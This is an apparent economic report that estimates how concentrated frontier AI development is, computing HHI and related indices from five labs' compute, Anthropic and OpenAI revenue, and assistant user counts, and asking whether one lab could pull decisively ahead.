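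The computing power of Google's and Meta's AI labs is hard to estimate because each parent company also uses its chips for other purposes. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI thinks about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models used 35% of the cloud compute and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall, which gives roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents. For Meta, it makes what it calls a "vibe-sy" guess that the lab had about half of the running chips and that the other half were used to recommend posts and advertisements.

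SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were in two Memphis data centres that SpaceX has described in detail. (The documentation gives SpaceXAI a median of 635,000 rather than the 615,000 in the launch announcement. Using the higher figure would lower the HHI over the five labs by less than ten points.)

The size of OpenAI's lead depends partly on which cloud chips are counted. Epoch AI counts the computing power that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models on their own platforms, because Anthropic pays for it. It leaves out the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, because OpenAI didn't pay for them. On a high estimate, including those chips would raise OpenAI's total by 25% to 2.18 million and its lead over DeepMind from 10% to 38%. But OpenAI probably couldn't have moved them to its own research, so leaving them out makes sense for questions about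 takeoff.

### The index over the five labs

The HHI, the sum of the squares of the five unrounded shares, is about 2,220 (this report's calculation from the medians above). The CR4 is 90%, and the equivalent number of firms is 10,000/2,220, or 4.5.

An HHI of 2,220 is above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, but so is the HHI of any five firms, which is at least 2,000. Differences in size between the labs add only about 220 points, and the rest comes from Epoch AI's decision to cover five labs. Epoch AI would in principle include the leading Chinese developers, but it started with American ones because it knows that industry better. It believes that no other developer had more compute than these five, so a missing lab could be at most about as big as SpaceXAI. Adding one lab of that size would lower the index to about 1,920, and adding two would lower it to about 1,680, below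 the threshold.

The next table recalculates the index using the ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals.

| Assumption | HHI | Leader | Leader's compute ÷ runner-up's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at their medians | 2,220 | OpenAI | 1.10 |
| All five at the low end | 2,180 | OpenAI | 1.24 |
| All five at the high end | 2,250 | DeepMind | 1.17 |
| OpenAI high, the others low | 2,660 | OpenAI | 2.17 |
| DeepMind high, the others low | 2,810 | DeepMind | 2.04 |

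When all the estimates are too high or too low together, the index barely changes, but the leader does. The chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind is only about 60%, assuming the errors in the estimates for the two labs are independent and roughly lognormal (this report's calculation). OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest. Epoch AI considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind", partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. The scenarios in the last two rows are very unlikely because they require one lab to be at the top of its interval and four to be at the bottom. Even in those scenarios, the leader would have only about twice as much compute as the runner-up.

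Epoch AI also gives rougher estimates for December 2024, in thousands of H100-equivalents: DeepMind 420, OpenAI 384, Meta 248, Anthropic 209 and SpaceXAI 203. These give an HHI of about 2,190. The labs' combined compute more than quadrupled during 2025, while the index rose by about 30 points, which is well within the error. A runaway leader would have to keep outgrowing the others, but the fastest-growing lab in 2025 was Anthropic, which had started in fourth place. Its compute grew by a factor of 5.7, and OpenAI's by 4.5.

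### The same five labs as part of the world total

The leading developers used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. Buyers need time to install them, so about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

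As shares of 16 million, the five labs contribute only about 325 points to a world HHI:

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

The total is 2.6 times the previous one, so the labs' contribution to the index falls by a factor of 2.6², or 6.8. With a total of 12 million the contribution is about 580, and with 20 million it is about 210. (These are this report's calculations.) A complete world index would also include the users of the remaining 62%. If none of them had more compute than OpenAI, they could add at most 61.7 × 10.9, or about 670 points. The world index would then be at most just under 1,000, which even the stricter merger guidelines treat as unconcentrated.

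The five labs' combined total is the better denominator for judging whether one lab is ahead of the others. The world total includes chips that don't help any lab keep pace at the frontier, such as those that rank Instagram posts, so it makes every lab look small. It is more useful for judging how easily the order could change. Six chips in ten were outside the leading labs, and a newcomer or the leader could in principle rent some of them. A low world index is therefore only weakly reassuring, because one lab could use those outside chips to grow very quickly.

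The two denominators also give different trends. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If the operating total also tripled, it was about 5.3 million at the end of 2024, and the five labs then contributed about 165 points to the world index. Their contribution doubled within a year, while the index among themselves stayed flat (this report's calculation). So the frontier developers' combined share of the world's compute grew, but no single developer pulled ahead of the others.

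### Owning chips, renting them and using them for research

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and since May 2026 Anthropic has also rented a data centre from SpaceX, the parent of one of its rivals. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google owned about a quarter of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. Those two shares add 25² + 10² = 725 points to an index of ownership, compared with only about 137 points from DeepMind's and Meta's labs in the index of use (this report's calculation). OpenAI, the largest user of computing power, would add almost nothing to an ownership index.

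Counting the chips each developer uses, rather than the chips it owns, is the better way to judge which projects can train strong models this year, because a lab with a multi-year lease can train just as well on rented chips as on its own. Ownership matters mainly for control, since a company that rents out chips could take them back.

Total use still combines research with serving customers, so a lab could have the largest fleet simply because it has the most users. OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development (R&D) and inference (running finished models). That left roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D. Anthropic uses a larger share of its compute for research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that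 less than a third of this went on serving customers.

If two-thirds of Anthropic's chips were doing R&D in December 2025, it would have had about 790,000 H100-equivalents for R&D, and OpenAI's lead over it would shrink from 46% in total compute to about 10% in research compute (this report's calculation). This is only a rough estimate, because the two-thirds share comes from a spending split that covers a later period and counts dollars, not chips. DeepMind may have been ahead of both labs, since Epoch AI finds weak evidence in Alphabet's accounts that DeepMind used about a million H100-equivalents for R&D. So the labs look more evenly matched on research compute, the part that matters most for a feedback loop inside a lab, and their order is even less certain.

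Outsiders could rank the labs by research compute if the labs published how they allocate their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this and gives the company's own figures. With the same figures from all five labs, anyone could calculate an HHI for research compute and update it every quarter.

### Shares of training compute

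Training a released model uses only part of a lab's research compute. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Nobody has good data on each developer's share of total training compute, but two studies estimate how many models were trained with nearly as much compute as the largest one.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would fall under laws that set training compute thresholds. They projected the world's total AI compute and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern in data from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast is that developers will release 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 that were trained with at least a tenth of the compute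 of the largest run so far. The 90% interval is about 6 to 35.

The count of fifteen models near the top may make the race look more open than it is, because it includes any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Kumar and Manning cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year. At that rate, a model with a tenth of the leader's compute is about eighteen months behind. The count also doesn't show how compute is distributed among the models. Fifteen equal runs have an HHI of 667, while one run with ten times the compute of each of the other fourteen gives an HHI of about 1,980 (this report's calculation). Some developers also release several models a year, so fifteen models might come from five labs.

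Kumar and Manning's "largest model share" is closer to a concentration measure. It is the fraction of a year's training compute, across all models in the data, that went into the largest one. GPT-3 accounted for 46% in 2020 and Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022, and the figure for 2024 is about 10%. A share of 46% puts the HHI over models between about 2,100 and 4,300, depending on how the remaining compute was divided. At 10%, the HHI is at most 1,000 (this report's calculation). By this measure, training compute became much less concentrated as more companies trained large models. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scales, but they built this expectation into their forecast, so the forecast isn't independent evidence for it.

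Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the same database but reports smaller numbers. Historically, a median of three models a year used more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run, and the trend implies 11 by 2030. The numbers are probably smaller mostly because Epoch AI counts from 2010, when far fewer organisations trained large models. Its other scenarios range from 3 models, if only one or two developers can keep paying for the largest clusters, to 56, if investment booms and spreads widely. The study therefore doesn't rule out either a near-monopoly or a crowded field.

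Ranking developers by their largest single machine gives yet another leader, xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of 500 systems, found that xAI's Colossus was the most powerful in March 2025. Three months earlier, xAI had the least total compute of the five labs by Epoch AI's median estimates. It had put most of its chips in one place, while the others spread theirs over several sites.

### Two labs that outgrow the rest of the world

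In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated what would happen if the strongest labs kept growing faster than the industry. In its example, two labs together have 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, while the world total triples. Their joint share is therefore multiplied by 4/3 each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year.

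If the two labs are always equal in size, they contribute half the square of their combined share to the HHI. The table shows this report's calculations, which apply this formula to Epoch AI's illustration.

| Years from the start | Joint share of world compute (%) | The two labs' part of the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 200 |
| 1 | 26.7 | 356 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 632 |
| 3 | 47.4 | 1,124 |
| 4 | 63.2 | 1,998 |
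| 5 | 84.3 | 3,552 |

When the two labs hold 40% each, they contribute 2 × 40² = 3,200 to the index. By then the index has risen sixteenfold and passed the 1,800 threshold, although neither lab has gained on the other. If one lab held 60% and the other 20%, they would contribute 4,000, only a quarter more, even though that situation is far closer to a local takeoff.

The starting point is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the world total of 16 million in December 2025. The growth rates are less certain, and the result is sensitive to them. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if the two labs' computing power still quadruples each year, their share would reach 80% in about seven years. But growth in the world total may be slowing. Epoch AI's Josh You, in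 *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and a stock eventually grows at the same rate as its additions. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, the two labs would reach 80% in only about three years.

Anthropic spent less than half as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, but spending data for 2026 suggest that the two labs are becoming more equal. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's president has testified that the company plans to spend about $50 billion over the whole of 2026.

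The projection can't run for much longer than five years, because nobody can use more than 100% of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically. Without such a boom, the compute index would tend to become very high just as the leaders' growth was slowing. Each leader could then outgrow the other mainly by outbidding it for chips.

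### Algorithms can create a lead that compute shares miss

Compute shares are a good proxy for a lead only if labs get similar results from similar amounts of compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a strong reason to doubt that they do. He writes that progress in algorithms has dominated recent gains in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

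A run of 10²⁶ operations is small relative to the labs' fleets. Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents, running at 30% of their peak 8-bit rate, could complete it in about 40 hours (this report's calculation). A developer with a tenth of that fleet would need less than three weeks. So a small company that knew the right methods would need thousands of chips, not millions, to reach the frontier. In practice it would also need to run many experiments to find its own methods, and experiments take up most of the compute.

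Outside estimates can be far off. In a reply to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks they may have needed half as much hardware as that guess implied. Nesov also notes that Kaplan's statement covers most, not all, Claude models, so the largest could still have used more. Kumar and Manning's counts rely on public estimates of this kind. If some of the best models used far less compute than the largest run, counting only models near that run would miss some that are near the frontier in ability.

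Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the two claims are compatible if labs find better algorithms by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this argument with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

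A lab with twice as much research compute as a rival and the same labour would improve its software 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast. With 10% more research compute, it would improve its software only about 4% faster (both figures are this report's calculations). The formula probably understates the value of compute to a lab where AI does a growing share of the labour, because that AI also runs on chips.

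Compute shares don't reflect a lead in algorithms that a lab has found and kept secret. Nesov estimates that methods which became available in 2026 get about three times as much out of each unit of training compute. If Anthropic alone had such methods and they applied to everything it did, its 1.19 million H100-equivalents would be as effective as 3.57 million. Its share of the five labs' total would be 42% in effective compute instead of 19%, and the HHI would be about 2,720 instead of 2,220 (this report's calculation). Anthropic would have more than twice as much effective compute as OpenAI but would still rank third in Epoch AI's figures.

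## Revenue from AI models

Anthropic used less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but by mid-2026 it was selling more. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes these figures from the prospectus that Anthropic amended on 2 November before its stock-market listing.

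OpenAI is still private, and its revenue figures reach the public through journalists. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts revenue at $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. Third-quarter revenue a year earlier is less certain. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that revenue nearly tripled in a year. *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a factor of 2.6, which implies about $3.8 billion.

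| Quarter | Anthropic ($bn) | OpenAI ($bn) | Anthropic's share of the two (%) | HHI | Leader's revenue ÷ runner-up's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 27 | 6,070 | 2.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 46 | 5,040 | 1.2 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 6.7 | 63 | 5,360 | 1.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 63 | 5,340 | 1.7 |

The shares, indices and ratios are this report's calculations. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue comes from *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), and OpenAI's is calculated from its 18% growth in the second quarter.

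An HHI for two firms can't fall below 5,000, so only the distance above 5,000 is informative. That distance was smaller at the end of the year than at the start, but the two companies had drawn level early in 2026 and then moved apart again, with Anthropic in front. The HHI doesn't show this change of leader because it is the same whichever company has 63%.

The companies also count sales differently. Dina notes that Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison, but using the same method for both probably wouldn't put OpenAI ahead. Their revenues would be equal only if OpenAI's method excluded 41% of Anthropic's reported revenue (this report's calculation).

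Growth rates matter more than shares for a local takeoff, but they depend heavily on the period chosen. Over the year to the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold and OpenAI's 2.6-fold. Another year like that would give Anthropic 89% of the pair's revenue, for an HHI of about 8,000 (this report's calculation). But between the second and third quarters Anthropic grew 47% and OpenAI 49%, and at those rates the shares would hardly change. After its revenue came close to OpenAI's, Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI for only one quarter.

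### Adding Google, xAI and the other developers

Google and xAI are harder to include because their parent companies report AI sales together with other revenue. Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through Google Cloud, which had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), up from $15.2 billion a year earlier (PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*). Google Cloud also rents out ordinary servers and storage, so these totals greatly overstate its Gemini sales. They also exclude whatever Gemini adds to Google's advertising income.

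xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, explains that this includes computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google. The segment's revenue a year earlier was only $813 million, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of the coding company Cursor and wider use of xAI's Grok models. Smalera puts Anthropic's rent at $1.25 billion a month. At the full rate that is $3.75 billion a quarter, or about half of the segment's revenue.

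When one company in a revenue index pays rent to another, the index counts that money twice. A customer pays Anthropic for Claude, and Anthropic counts the payment as revenue. Anthropic then pays some of the money to SpaceX as rent, and SpaceX counts it again. A cloud company that resells Claude may add a third entry for the part it keeps.

The next table shows how much the treatment of Google and xAI matters. The middle row subtracts Anthropic's rent from SpaceX's 2026 figure and assumes that models brought in a tenth of Google Cloud's revenue at both dates, though that fraction is invented.

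| Revenue included | HHI, Q3 2025 | HHI, Q3 2026 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic only | 6,070 | 5,340 | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Also SpaceX's AI segment without Anthropic's rent, and a tenth of Google Cloud | 3,430 | 3,590 | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Also the whole of both segments | 5,520 | 3,260 | Google both times |

All six values are this report's calculations, and all are far above the US threshold of 1,800. Whether AI revenue became more or less concentrated in 2026 is much less certain, because the answer depends on how much of Google Cloud's revenue is assumed to come from models. The middle row, which assumes a tenth, rises slightly, but if the share were a third, it would fall from about 3,490 to 3,020.

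CR4 is 100% because the total includes only four firms. It excludes Meta, the Chinese developers and many smaller companies. If these companies together earned 15% as much as the four did at both dates (an invented figure), CR4 would be 87% each time, even though the leading developer changed during the year between them. The middle row's HHIs would drop to about 2,590 and 2,720, plus at most 100 points for the added firms (this report's calculations).

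The companies also sell different things. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and earns about half its revenue from consumers, according to 凤凰网. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for each token that a model reads or writes. An antitrust economist would probably treat consumer subscriptions and sales to businesses as separate markets, and OpenAI might well lead the consumer market.

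### Monthly figures move faster

Private AI companies often announce a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that the run rate had reached $9 billion when 2025 ended. It then climbed to $14 billion in February, $19 billion a month later and $30 billion in April, and passed $47 billion by late May.

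If OpenAI's revenue is held at its first-quarter pace of about $22.7 billion a year, Anthropic's rise from $9 billion to $30 billion increases its share of the two companies' combined revenue from 28% to 57%. The HHI for the pair falls from about 5,930 to 5,100 (this report's calculation). The two largest sellers of AI models therefore switched places in about four months. An index published once a year could easily miss such a change, and a merger case can take more than four months to decide.

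A growing company's run rate is also higher than the revenue in its accounts. OpenAI ended September with a run rate of about $50 billion, while its revenue for the whole quarter was equivalent to $40 billion a year. Calculating market shares from one company's run rate and another's quarterly revenue therefore gives the first company too large a share.

OpenAI's revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, but its share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue fell from 54% to 37% because Anthropic's sales more than doubled. This is weak evidence about how readily customers switch providers, since many of Anthropic's new sales may have come from uses of AI that nobody had previously paid for.

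### Du's series for model services

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of developers' token prices, provides the longest series of HHIs for this industry. The series covers the inference market.

| Quarter | HHI | Equivalent number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Q1 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Q3 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| Q1 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

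The indices are from Du, and the last column was calculated for this report. Over the same three years, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% and CR4 fell from about 95% to 81%. The share of the Chinese developer DeepSeek rose from zero to 13% within eighteen months.

It is unclear what Du's market shares measure. Du collected prices for 318 models from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, along with 62 milestone prices and Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models. None of these data show how much any developer sold. Du acknowledges that the lack of transaction data made "proxy-based market share estimation" necessary, but doesn't name the proxy.

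A rough check suggests that Du's market shares are not shares of revenue. OpenAI earned about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If that was 34% of the market, the whole market was worth about $16.8 billion, and DeepSeek's 13% share would be $2.2 billion (this report's calculation). That is more than Anthropic had earned two quarters earlier, although DeepSeek is known mainly for its low prices. The check is imprecise because OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions and Du's market may not, but the shares look more like shares of use, or a mixture of use and revenue.

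The downward trend is more credible than any single value. Korinek and Vipra's revenue shares gave a minimum of 2,470 for the end of 2023, or 4,810 if Microsoft is counted as part of OpenAI. Du's value of 3,215 for early 2024 lies between the two. New developers certainly entered the market, and prices certainly fell.

Du concludes that the market moved from "highly concentrated" to "moderately concentrated" and is correcting itself, and that antitrust action is therefore less urgent. The change of category depends on Du's use of the 2010 threshold of 2,500. The threshold has been 1,800 since 2023, so a market at 2,086 still counts as highly concentrated.

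The second part is also doubtful. The index fell by 1,343 points in the first year, 925 in the second and only 204 in the third, so the decline had nearly stopped. The series also ends just before Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.8 billion to $17 billion a quarter.

### Why economists connect the HHI with profit margins

The HHI has a precise economic meaning in a standard model of competition that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838. In this model, several firms sell an identical product, and each decides how much to produce while taking the others' output as given. The price P falls as total output Q rises.

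Let firm i produce qᵢ, with each extra unit costing it cᵢ. One more unit brings in the price P, but it also lowers the price slightly on everything else the firm sells. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the cost:

P + P′qᵢ = cᵢ

P′ is the change in price per extra unit of output, so it is negative. Rearranging and dividing by P gives the firm's profit margin on its last unit:

(P − cᵢ)/P = −P′qᵢ/P = sᵢ/ε

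Here sᵢ is the firm's market share as a fraction, qᵢ/Q. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage increase in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by 1%. The last step uses ε = −P/(P′Q).

A firm with a larger share therefore has a wider margin, because it captures more of the benefit when it holds back output to support the price. To get the average margin across the industry, weight each firm's margin by its share and add them up:

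average margin = Σ sᵢ × (sᵢ/ε) = (Σ sᵢ²)/ε = H/ε

H is the HHI divided by 10,000. Each firm's share is squared because it both determines the firm's margin and is the weight on that margin.

For OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, H = 0.534. If ε is 2, the formula gives Anthropic a margin of about 31%, OpenAI about 19%, and the pair an average of 0.534/2, or about 27% (this report's calculation, with an invented elasticity).

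### Where the formula breaks down for AI developers

The companies' accounts are very different from this. Dina reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% at Anthropic and −109% at OpenAI, which lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Weighted by revenue, the average is about −31% (this report's calculation).

Part of the difference comes from how margin is defined. Cournot's margin compares the price with the cost of serving one more customer, while operating margins also subtract research, training and salaries. On Cournot's definition, Anthropic may be very profitable. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Subtracting the third quarter's $17 billion leaves about $16.2 billion for the first half. Based on Downing's figures, the computing cost of serving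 customers in that half was below a third of $8.9 billion, or under $3 billion, which gives a margin of more than 80% after computing costs (this report's calculation). The true margin is lower because Anthropic has other costs that grow with sales, such as payments to cloud partners.

A margin near 80% would raise a different problem. Given Anthropic's 57% of the pair's first-half revenue, the formula would require an elasticity of about 0.7, meaning that a 10% price cut across the industry would raise use by only 7%. That seems low for a product that people are finding new uses for every month. A better explanation is that the products aren't identical. Du found prices ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, and a developer whose model is the best at writing code can charge more for it than the developer's market share implies.

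Cournot's firms also maximise this year's profit. A developer that expects today's customers to bring future profits will charge less than the model predicts. If each extra sale is worth v in future profit, the firm acts as though its cost were lower by v, and the average margin becomes

H/ε − v/P

In the example above, if v is 40% of the price, the average margin is 27% − 40% = −13%, so on average the firms sell below cost in a market with an HHI of 5,340. A high index can therefore coexist with very low prices for as long as investors will fund the losses. This may describe OpenAI, which has made "aggressive price cuts" according to The Straits Times, although its losses could also come entirely from research.

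A third assumption is that firms can produce as much as they choose. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to computing power bought under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term deals (Nolan). A developer that has run out of chips can't respond to a rival's price as Cournot describes. Its market share then depends on how much capacity it reserved a year or two earlier.

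### Concentration is not market power

Economists doubted the HHI as a measure of market power long before anyone applied it to AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises three warnings from 2019. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton object to inferring market power directly from concentration and want economists to study each industry in detail. Chad Syverson stresses that conclusions about market power depend on how economists define and measure it. Carl Shapiro points out that a broad national figure may not match any real market, and that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers.

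Cournot's own model illustrates Shapiro's last point. Let the price be 100 minus total output, and let two firms each have a cost of 40 per unit. Each produces 20 units, the price is 60 and the HHI is 5,000. Now one firm finds a method that cuts its cost to 10. It expands to 40 units, the other shrinks to 10, the price falls to 50 and the HHI rises to 6,800. Customers are better off in the more concentrated market. (The numbers are invented, and the results are this report's calculations.)

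Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Du records that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for one such model, o1, in late 2024, and that DeepSeek released another, R1, in early 2025 at $0.55, a 96% discount. Du argues that the high price reflected market power, since otherwise nobody could have sold a reasoning model so cheaply. This assumes that DeepSeek covered its costs and that the two models cost about the same to run, neither of which is certain. Still, Du's HHI fell only 360 points over the two quarters to early 2025, far too little to predict a price cut of that size.

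The choice of market can reverse the trend in measured concentration. Akimitsu cites one study in which American concentration rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014, and another in which the median index for narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019.

Akimitsu replies to the critics that a concentration figure is informative when the boundary of the market falls where substitution is hard. By that standard, the HHI works well for the advanced packaging of AI chips and for the most advanced chip-printing machines, because nobody can build a frontier chip without them. Packaging scores 8,100, and the machines score 10,000 because one company makes them all.

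This is a good defence of the index, but it gives less support to an index for model revenue, because a company that dislikes one developer's prices can often move its work to another developer's model. The HHI is still useful as a first screen in such a market because it is easy to calculate and helps an agency decide where to look more closely. The agency should then examine the cost of switching, the gap between prices and running costs, and what happens when a new developer enters.

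The economists' objection matters less for detecting a local takeoff than for antitrust. In Cournot's example, one firm's better method raises the HHI while lowering prices. An antitrust agency would be wrong to object to that rise, but someone watching for a local takeoff would want to know about it. Advertising or a cheaper lease could also raise the index, though, so a rise is only a reason to look for the cause.

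### What revenue can buy

Revenue matters to a local takeoff mainly because it pays for computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months (AP). Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which would not quite cover the $70 billion. It could also draw on $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit (Nolan).

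An AI company can spend more than a rival with higher revenue if investors cover the difference. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion and adjusted loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of $20.9 billion. Anthropic's 15% margin implies adjusted costs of about $14.4 billion. OpenAI therefore had 37% of the two companies' combined revenue but about 59% of their combined spending, assuming they make similar adjustments (this report's calculation).

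Google can also draw on money from Alphabet's other businesses. Alphabet's operating income was $40.6 billion in the quarter, most of it from outside the cloud business (Xinhua). That income was more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenues. SpaceX's AI segment invested $16.4 billion, over twice what it earned (EconoTimes). A developer with a small share of model revenue could therefore outspend the leader for years if its parent company were willing to fund it.

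Valuations reflect investors' guesses about future profits, and in November 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations were closer together than their sales. OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion at its listing (The Straits Times). Anthropic accounted for 53% of the two companies' combined value and 63% of their combined revenue (this report's calculation). Investors apparently didn't expect either company to gain a large lead over the other. But they may have ignored the possibility of a takeoff, or assumed that shares would be worth little after one.

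When chips are scarce, a growing share of revenue helps a developer mainly by letting it outbid other developers for the chips that have been made.

Revenue doesn't include unreleased models or the work that a developer's models do for the developer itself. An AI that wrote most of a company's research code would appear in the company's accounts as a cost. Price cuts also make revenue a less accurate measure of usage. Anthropic's cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan), although customers were using its models more.

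Costs growing faster than sales can be a sign that a developer has started to keep its best systems for itself. Anthropic's accounts for the second and third quarters gave no sign that it was turning customers away to free up chips for research. Revenue rose 47% between the two quarters, while operating expenses rose about 46% (this report's calculation), excluding $2 billion in third-quarter charges for matching employees' donations to charity. With those charges included, expenses rose 65%, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion.

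## Users and tokens served

OpenAI earned less than Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, but far more people used its products. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said in early November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives a figure of about 900 million for February. Most ChatGPT users do not pay for it.

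User counts show who supplies AI to the public. In Matthew Barnett's terms, they measure service provision and, less directly, control. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collects the latest counts for five assistants.

| Assistant | Users (million) | Period | Date of count | Who counted | Share of the sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,200 | Week | September 2026 | OpenAI | 34.7 |
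| Meta AI | 1,000 | Month | May 2025 | Meta | 28.9 |
| Gemini | 900 | Month | May 2026 | Google | 26.0 |
| Claude | 245 | Month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower (estimate) | 7.1 |
| Grok | 117 | Month | March 2026 | SpaceX | 3.4 |
| Sum | 3,462 | | | | 100 |

The shares are this report's calculations. They give an HHI of about 2,770, equivalent to 3.6 equal-sized firms. ChatGPT has 1.2 times as many users as Meta AI, but Meta has not updated its figure since May 2025. If Meta AI has grown by more than a fifth since then, it is ahead of ChatGPT.

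The list omits Microsoft's Copilot and the Chinese assistants, and including them could change the index a lot. If Copilot and four Chinese assistants had 200 million users each (an invented figure), the HHI would fall to about 1,770, just below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, even though the five companies in the table would have as many users as before.

### One person, several assistants

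Market shares are supposed to divide up a fixed total. Each dollar spent on a subscription goes to one seller, but someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts once for OpenAI and again for Google. The sum of 3.46 billion users therefore counts some people more than once.

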